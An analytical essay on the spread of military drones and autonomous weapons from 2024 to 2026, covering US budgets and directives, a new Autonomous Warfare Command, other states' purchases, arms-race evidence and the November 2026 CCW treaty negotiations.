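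The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises "the slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine. It lists drone and counter-drone technology among the areas that need more money. But the committee objected that the administration repeatedly requested money for core programmes as one-time spending, outside the regular annual budget. Congress had approved a large sum of this kind in 2025, and almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts and other obligations. The committee argued that firms will not build factories without steady orders.

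The Senate Appropriations Committee's defense bill moves nearly $69 billion from one-time to regular funding. The largest munitions item in the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, is $40.6 billion for long-term contracts for nine types of missile, including the Patriot and the Tomahawk. Newer munitions, including low-cost cruise missiles, get $1.9 billion. The bill thus provides about 21 times as much for established missiles as for newer munitions, though counting drones funded elsewhere in the bill would narrow the gap.

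The fighting of 2026 helps explain both sums. The committee writes that the year's operations exposed how few munitions the United States had in stock. The senators chose mainly to buy more of the expensive missiles that had run short, which firms already make and commanders trust, rather than cheap substitutes.

In a further Pentagon reorganisation at the start of July 2026, Hegseth put offensive and defensive unmanned systems under a single manager, who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In November he issued guidance to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons, and then a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

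Congress also passes an annual policy bill, which authorises programmes but does not fund them. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), both chambers published versions that day that still differed on some points.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on common standards for small drones, places to test and train with them, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and taking low-cost weapons from development into production. Another section calls for a plan and report on "drone-centric reconnaissance and security formations". Such formations are probably at an early stage if Congress still needs a plan for them.

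The same bill restricts cuts to the fleet of MQ-9 Reapers, large reusable drones of the type that fared badly against organised air defences in Ukraine, and provides for long-term purchases of F-35 fighters and destroyers. Congress is adding cheap drones to the existing force and shows little sign of being willing to give up much of that force to pay for them. This avoids the danger Kuo identified, of stripping existing forces to pay for unproven ones, but it also means that cheap drones have to compete for money with everything the services already own.

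### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required Hegseth to update the directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September and the Pentagon to review it every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without publishing it, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

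The order calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify which rules should change. Elsewhere the memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to keep AI systems reliable and controllable and test them rigorously. A revision could follow these instructions by cutting a stage of senior review or adding tests for software that learns.

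The memorandum mentions neither Ukraine nor Iran. Its stated reasons for faster adoption are excessive bureaucracy under earlier administrations and competitors who use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Robert Work had worried about such competitors in 2016, long before either war. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence that combat changed American policy, although the officials who drafted it had obviously followed both wars.

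Combat more clearly influenced those who wanted to slow the revision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the use of AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran added to Democrats' fears that the administration would weaken safeguards. American forces had mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled a military site, reportedly because of outdated data.

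In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that an allied government would withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace. Even a weapon that performed well in tests could be tricked this way, because the enemy would choose the conditions.

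Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the armed forces would want reliable weapons anyway, and that Congress could usefully write the central role of human judgement into law. A Pentagon official told the same outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but permits autonomous weapons.

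The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), so outsiders will find it hard to judge what any revision changes in practice. If no weapon has ever failed the review, removing a stage might change very little.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put the review process into law. Its June draft of the annual policy bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon.

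Testing requirements can only be met if there are staff to carry them out. The Senate draft gave the job of checking these weapons to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. A government audit covered by Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, found that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

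The memorandum also affects which firms can sell AI to the armed forces. Contracts must ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. These rules followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused early in 2026 to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. An army needs to know that its software will work in a war, but strict terms may drive away some suppliers, even though the same memorandum tells agencies to avoid depending on a single one.

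### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. It would be the twelfth American combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands normally run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, while the army, navy and other services buy equipment and train people. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it could also do some buying and training.

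In a speech quoted in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth said that "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars". He said the lesson was the importance of a system built to adapt, in which soldiers, engineers and businesses improve weapons together. The evidence supports this view, because jammers caught up with new frequencies so quickly that a large stock of any single drone would soon have lost value.

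It is less clear that a new headquarters would produce such a system. Ukraine's Delta software and its best drone units began as bottom-up efforts, and the state organised them later. Hegseth promised to move money and decisions closer to front-line units, but a four-star command in peacetime cannot learn from combat which of its drones no longer work.

The Senate committee's June draft had already proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command before the speech. The command would be responsible for joint training, doctrine and preparing forces for use by the other commands. Hegseth and the senators may both have learned from Ukraine's separate drone branch.

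A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415, in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. The battle is a poor example of new technology because longbowmen had already defeated the French at Crécy in 1346, and, as Vincent points out, France eventually won the Hundred Years' War.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the schedule that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set on 30 November:

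| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces, including on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the powers the command needs |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. The deadline for conferring with Congress falls more than three weeks after the negotiated policy bill for 2027 is published. If that bill lacks a power the command needs, the next annual bill would normally pass around December 2027, too late for the October target. West and Strasiser's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers the department already has. That might be enough to open a headquarters, but a later secretary could take the powers back.

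If Stephen Peter Rosen is right that new ways of fighting need a route to promotion for their specialists, the career fields may matter more than the headquarters. It will take years to find out whether the new specialists reach senior rank. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. As of early December 2026, the command had an approved mission and a planning team but no permanent commander.

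### China

China was interested in autonomous warfare before the full-scale war in Ukraine. Its defence white paper of July 2019 described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI takes over more of the sensing, deciding and fighting. Chinese strategists found evidence in Ukraine for a doctrine they had already adopted, much as German tank officers did in the Spanish Civil War.

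The war's influence is easier to see on narrower points. In April 2022, two months after the invasion, researchers at a Chinese military institute published a paper on how to track and disable Starlink, the American satellite network that was keeping Ukrainian units connected. They were responding to the military value Starlink had just shown in the fighting. Chinese military writers have also discussed cheap drones, the survival of command posts and the risk that a short war becomes a long one.

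China's purchases are much harder to trace to the war. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones, and lasers for shooting down small drones. Weapons shown at a parade may be only display models, and their appearance does not establish how many exist or whether a unit can use them. Large aircraft and submarines take many years to design, so several of these projects probably began before 2022. The government does not publish spending figures detailed enough to show whether orders for small drones rose after the invasion.

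China could quickly expand its military drone production if it chose to, because its factories make most of the world's small civilian drones and many of their parts. Counting only the drones in its military units would therefore understate what it could field after a few months of war. The United States is trying to build a similar industry through military orders.

Chinese leaders' own accounts tie the country's 1993 military strategy to the Gulf War. Similar accounts of what they learned from Ukraine may not appear for decades. Until then, the only evidence that the war in Ukraine changed Chinese purchases is their timing and published articles, many of which repeat what the writers' superiors already believed.

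### Taiwan, Britain and Germany

Taiwan has the strongest reason to copy Ukraine, since it also faces a much larger neighbour. In 2022 its government began organising local firms to build military drones. In June 2024 the United States approved the sale of about 1,000 loitering munitions to Taiwan for roughly $360 million, and the first arrived in 2025. In July 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry sought to buy almost 50,000 Taiwanese-made drones over two years.

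Funding such plans has been harder for Taiwan. In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion over eight years, partly for drones, but the opposition, which controlled the legislature, at first blocked debate on it. Taiwan's parties disagreed even though they were watching the same war and facing the same threat, so those two factors alone cannot explain what a state buys.

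Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 drew heavily on the war in Ukraine. It proposed that the army get 20% of its striking power from crewed vehicles such as tanks, 40% from reusable drones and 40% from single-use weapons. The government missed its autumn 2025 deadline for an investment plan showing how it would pay for the review. Britain delivered large numbers of drones to Ukraine before its own army had reorganised.

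Germany moved in the opposite order. In February 2026 the parliament's budget committee approved roughly half a billion euros for loitering munitions from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. The first munitions are meant for the brigade Germany is stationing in Lithuania. A contract and a named brigade are firmer evidence of change than a percentage in a review. But the purchase is partly a response to the Russian threat, which would have led Germany to buy more weapons of some kind even if drones had performed badly in Ukraine.

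| State | Main documents | Money | Weapons and units |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Drone memo of 2025, NSPM-11, mission of the new command | About $1 billion planned for Replicator, roughly $54 billion requested for its successor | Hundreds of Replicator systems and a LUCAS squadron |
| China | White paper of 2019 | No published breakdown | Large drones on display in 2025, numbers unknown |
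| Taiwan | Plan for almost 50,000 drones | About $360 million for American munitions, special budget delayed | First American munitions delivered in 2025 |
| Britain | Review of 2025 | Investment plan late | 100,000 drones delivered to Ukraine in 2025 |
| Germany | No comparable document | Roughly €0.5 billion approved | Munitions intended for one brigade |

### Cheap quantity and its limits

*Battles of Precise Mass*, Horowitz's 2024 article in Foreign Affairs, sets out the case for these purchases. For decades, armies had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Commercial electronics and better software have made accuracy cheap, so a state can now have both numbers and precision, a combination Horowitz calls "precise mass". He thinks the United States still needs expensive weapons but can no longer rely on them alone.

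How far this is right depends on the target. Suppose a LUCAS costs $35,000 and carries 18 kilograms of explosive, a Tomahawk costs $2 million and carries about 450 kilograms, and 70% of the Tomahawks hit. The drones then hit more targets per dollar if more than 1.2% of them get through, but about 31% must get through to match the Tomahawks in explosive delivered per dollar. Cheap drones are therefore attractive against radars, fuel tanks and parked aircraft, which a small warhead can wreck, and much less so against a bunker or a large warship.

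Sceptics reply that cheap drones have done well in Ukraine because of conditions that would not exist in a war over Taiwan. The front in Ukraine has moved slowly, so pilots learn the ground and set up relays and workshops close behind it. Neither air force can operate freely over the other's territory, which helps crews and supply trucks survive. Most of the targets are within about 20 kilometres. *Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 CNAS study by Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell, argues that many of the drones used in Ukraine could not cover the distances of the Pacific.

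Slow drones have trouble hitting distant moving ships, even when they have the range. Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, too far for either a LUCAS or a basic Shahed. Okinawa is about 630 kilometres away, within reach of both, but a Shahed flying at 185 kilometres an hour would take 3.4 hours to cover that distance. In that time, a ship moving at 20 knots travels about 126 kilometres, almost the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. It could be anywhere in an area of about 50,000 square kilometres around its last known position.

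The drone would then need either a data link, which the enemy can jam, or software to search for and recognise a ship. Pacific distances therefore make autonomy more useful and the cheapest drones less suitable. Each camera, radar or satellite terminal also raises the price, so a drone that could find the ship may cost too much to use in the numbers seen in Ukraine.

Taiwan's own forces have a much easier problem, because an invasion fleet has to come to them. A small drone launched from the beach covers ten kilometres in six minutes, while a ship moves less than four kilometres in that time. Taiwan could hide short-range drones along the coast before a war, but it would have trouble bringing in more, because China could block its ports, whereas Ukraine receives supplies over its land borders.

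American commanders have adapted Ukraine's use of drones to the Taiwan Strait. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the strait with unmanned weapons, creating a "hellscape" that would delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. The plan requires many drones to be near Taiwan when the fighting starts, so it depends on access to allied bases and enough warning.

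The war with Iran partly weakens the sceptics' case, since both sides used cheap long-range drones without a static front. But most of the known targets were fixed, and American and Israeli aircraft could operate over Iran more freely than they could expect to over China. Other states can reasonably conclude from Ukraine that they need large stocks, fast software updates and cheap defences, because these needs do not depend on the width of the front. The case for buying particular drones is much weaker, especially for small FPV drones for American units, which would have to cross an ocean before using them.

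## From 2024 to 2026: whether this is an arms race, and the attempts to limit it

In an arms race, two states that are already rivals increase their spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Rising drone orders alone don't prove there is one, because several states can buy more drones after the same war without reacting to each other. Russia and Ukraine meet all these conditions, but war would raise their spending anyway. The United States and China are rivals, and American officials cite China when they ask for money. But nobody outside the Chinese government can say how fast China's spending on autonomous weapons is growing, or why.

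### Spending and numbers

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which estimates every country's military spending, has reported these growth rates after inflation:

| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| China | 4.2% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Russia | 9.2% | 24% | 38% |
| Ukraine | 640% | 51% | 2.9% |

American and Chinese military spending grew faster each year, but the growth stayed below the 10% that Wallace took as a sign of an arms race. Russia passed that level in 2023 and 2024, and Ukraine in 2022 and 2023. Much of both countries' spending went on soldiers' pay and ammunition, which a country at war needs whatever its enemy is buying. By 2024, Ukraine's military already took about a third of national income, so the country had little more to spend, a limit Richardson called fatigue. Its low growth that year therefore doesn't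 mean it had stopped competing.

Drone production grew much faster than total spending. President Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that Russia would make ten times as many in 2024. Ukraine bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. These are the governments' own figures. Stocks grew more slowly than output because crews use up most drones soon after delivery. Neither government publishes how many of its drones have terminal guidance or how many can select their own targets.

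In the United States, the strongest sign of a race is the request of roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027. Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI, at 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, was too small to count as an arms race. His figure covered only AI research and development, so it isn't strictly comparable with the new request. But if Congress granted the request in full and cut nothing else, total spending would rise by about 5% in a year, half of Wallace's threshold, and autonomous weapons would no longer be a negligible part of the budget.

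The request shows only what the administration wants, so it does not by itself overturn Scharre's judgement. The Senate's spending bill favours established missiles, and a small request can follow a large one. Scharre's judgement would need revising if Congress provided most of the money, the Pentagon signed multi-year contracts, and Chinese orders rose in response.

China publishes too little to test that last condition. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes Georgetown University research on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. The requests show the armed forces building prototype software to pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. They show what the armed forces want to develop, but not how many weapons they have bought.

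### Who is responding to whom

Jamming led to fibre-optic drones, Ukraine's Delta system to Russia's Svod, and Russia's Shahed raids to cheap Ukrainian interceptors. These responses are better evidence of an arms race than the budgets, because each side was reacting to a particular weapon or system that the other was using.

The American side of the competition with China is also easy to document. Hicks, for example, presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. China's motives are less clear. According to Hiebert, the Georgetown researchers suggest that China's leaders want to automate partly because they distrust their own officers. Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption has removed more than half of the top commanders since 2022. Automating to depend less on generals would be a domestic motive rather than a reaction to American drones, and Wallace's definition of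 an arms race excludes spending with domestic causes. China could have both motives, and procurement notices can't show which matters more.

The competition between the United States and China is therefore a security dilemma that may be turning into an arms race in one class of weapon. Russia and Ukraine are already in an arms race. They compete mostly on the quality of their weapons, and mostly in weapons that people still control.

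### Whether smaller wars make a great-power war more likely

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues started from the assumption that smaller wars add much less to catastrophic risk than great-power war does, and examined whether the evidence supports it. They counted wars between a great power and a lesser one, such as the war in Ukraine, as smaller wars. For each way such wars might add to the risk, they drew a causal model, split it into factors where the evidence allowed, and used past cases and existing research to judge whether each factor would rise or fall.

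Their model for battlefield testing is a simple product:

chance of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars do not change the risk of war between great powers. Suppose the great powers have a crisis every five years and one crisis in 20 leads to war. The risk is 1% a year, and an instability effect of 1.2 would raise it to 1.2%. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper does not estimate the size of the effect.

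They consider it "close to certain" that wars speed the development and spread of military AI. Their examples include Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and the exchange of battlefield lessons and parts among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But they call the effect on the chance of great-power war "genuinely open". That effect depends on whether the new weapons favour attack, whether states are truly racing or just modernising, and whether a race would end in war or in stable deterrence.

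The near-certain finding is sound for countries that are fighting and for their suppliers. It is less secure for countries that are only watching, and the paper acknowledges that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war. The ratings are also hard to interpret. The paper says it uses the British intelligence services' scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 75%, but one of its most common ratings, "somewhat likely", is not on that scale.

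The Cold War fits the argument poorly, because none of its dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders then had hours to decide and reliable ways to talk to each other, and that AI may weaken both safeguards. Their forecast is plausible, but no crisis has yet tested it.

### Two readings of attack and defence in Ukraine

The ground war in Ukraine seems to favour the defender. Drones watch the front constantly, and tanks that gather for an attack soon come under fire. Kempkey and colleagues write that massed armoured assaults now lead to ruinous losses. Both armies now often attack with a few soldiers at a time, and the front moves slowly. If other governments expect the same in their own wars, they should see less to gain from invading and less to fear from a neighbour's drones.

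A government that fears a long-range drone attack has a reason to strike first in a crisis, or at least to keep its forces on constant alert. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bombers on several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Russia no longer builds some of these bombers, so the cheap drones caused losses it could not replace.

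Both readings can be correct, because they concern the two separate questions that Jervis identified. Drones make it harder to seize territory, but they also reward a surprise attack on exposed and valuable targets. In a war over Taiwan, for example, drones hidden along the coast could help sink an invasion fleet, while aircraft parked in the open on Okinawa could tempt China to attack them first.

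The balance between attack and defence may also change as numbers grow. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides invest more in a weapon, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. A few extra drones can slip through gaps in a thin defence, but once the defender can cover every approach, further attackers achieve much less. Ukraine's cheap interceptors seem to have brought it closer to that point than the Gulf states were in March 2026. Shelters for aircraft would have a similar effect. The advantage of long-range attack may therefore be temporary, but a government could still face a crisis before its defences are ready.

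### How use in combat affects limits

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international norms, argue that standards of acceptable conduct grow out of practice as well as treaties. When armies design, test and use a weapon in the same way for years, people come to regard that use as normal, even if no government ever defended it in public. Their main example is air defence, where crews of automated systems have long had only seconds to check the machine's recommendations. Most governments now accept this. The same could happen with attack drones. Armies already accept terminal guidance, and letting the software search again for a lost target would seem a small step.

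It is hard to tell whether such a norm is forming, because few cases are certain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons are "already a reality". Yet Swissinfo reports that at a press conference in Geneva, neither the UN nor the ICRC could confirm that such weapons had ever been used. This doesn't refute Bode and Huelss, since a practice can spread without publicity. But it makes their theory hard to test, because outsiders can't easily distinguish quiet acceptance from an absence of use.

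An army that has used the weapon in combat also has more to lose from a ban, because it now has factories, trained crews and proof that the weapon works. This probably strengthens resistance to a treaty but did not create it. The previous CCW review conference also failed to start negotiations in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States and Russia were already among the opponents.

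Using a weapon in war can instead lead states to ban it. In 1925, ten years after the gas attack at Ypres, states signed the Geneva Protocol against using gas in war. But respirators had made gas less effective by then, and the protocol let governments keep making it. Many also reserved the right to retaliate with it. States did not ban possession or set up inspections until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Drones have been far more useful to armies than gas was, so armies would give up much more under a similar ban.

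War can also lead states to abandon a ban. Most states agreed in 1997 to outlaw anti-personnel mines because the mines kept maiming civilians after wars had ended. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had all accepted the treaty for more than a decade, gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia.

### A summit and a vote

Some governments have tried voluntary rules. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce non-binding declarations. More than 60 countries, including the United States, supported the 2024 declaration in Seoul. China did not, though it had endorsed the first one, in The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused.

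The war with Iran cannot explain the fall in support, because the war began only at the end of that month. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their adversaries. If they would all prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, the game is a stag hunt instead, and they lack trust. Horowitz, whom Hiebert quotes, warned that the UN talks in particular risked "becoming increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

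Support in the United Nations looks much broader. The First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, votes on autonomous weapons each autumn:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2026 count comes from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted in favour in 2024 but changed sides in 2025, after a change of president, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than any new lesson from Ukraine.

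States could vote for the resolution without supporting a treaty. The 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", and an instrument need not be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028.

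The review conference opened on 16 November, and a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted its first day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued the talks informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

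*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed wording grew weaker through the week. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording are specific enough to check.

| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
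| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Treaty supporters gave way because they feared ending up with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had argued on the Friday that failing to reach a deal would be terrible for the world, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026).

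The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. They have not yet decided what, if anything, it will prohibit.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the group's previous task as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group now has to write the instrument itself, which is some progress. But the instrument's nature is still undecided, and the United States or Russia can still veto a binding text in 2028. The main gain is that states will have a complete draft, which supporters could take to negotiations elsewhere if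 the CCW fails again.

### The case for and against a treaty

Supporters of limits say that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. Under those laws, a commander must judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC points out that users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where, so they can't make that judgement about a particular attack. The software may also fail to recognise someone the law protects, such as a wounded soldier.

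Russia replies that existing law governs these weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms and argued in a 2018 paper for the CCW that more precise, automated weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Both governments may also fear that a treaty would bind them while their rivals cheated.

Existing law already prohibits attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify how large an area a drone may search, for how long, or how much its user must know about what is there. A treaty could set such limits without banning every weapon that meets the Pentagon's definition, which covers ship defences that few states would give up.

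States could negotiate a treaty without the opponents, as they did for the mine ban in 1997 and the ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The opponents could not then veto the treaty, and it might still influence countries that refused to sign. But it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, and the departures from the mine treaty suggest that members who feel threatened may leave.

### Why software is hard to verify

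Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images and look for chemicals in a factory. But an autonomous drone can look exactly like a piloted one, and a software update can turn one into the other. A government that showed inspectors its code would reveal military secrets, and it could install different code the next day.

Violations are hard to detect, which makes restraint less attractive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country that cheats gains one point now and, if its rival notices, loses one point in every later round. Let d be the value the country places on the next round relative to the present one, and p the chance that the rival notices. The later losses add up to d + d² + d³ and so on, or d/(1 − d), so cheating brings no net gain if p × d/(1 − d) is at least 1, which means d must be at least 1/(1 + p). With certain detection, this gives the earlier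 figure of one half. If the rival notices only one violation in ten, d must be at least 0.91, and a government that fears war soon would find it hard to give the future that much weight.

Wreckage can provide some evidence, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but a state that wanted to hide a violation could encrypt the drone's data and add an unused antenna.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another method in 2013. For each attack, the army would keep a record of the video and of who approved the strike. It would send an international body only a hash, a short code computed from the record that reveals nothing about its contents. If another state later questioned the attack, the army would produce the record and inspectors would recompute the hash, which would differ if the record had been altered.

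This would prevent an army from rewriting its records, but not from recording a false approval or leaving out a secret attack. A drone that loses its link to jamming and then chooses a target usually destroys its own record when it explodes, so the army may have no record of the attacks that most need checking. Limits on features that outsiders can see, such as maximum flight time or warhead size, would be easier to verify but would restrict piloted drones just as much.
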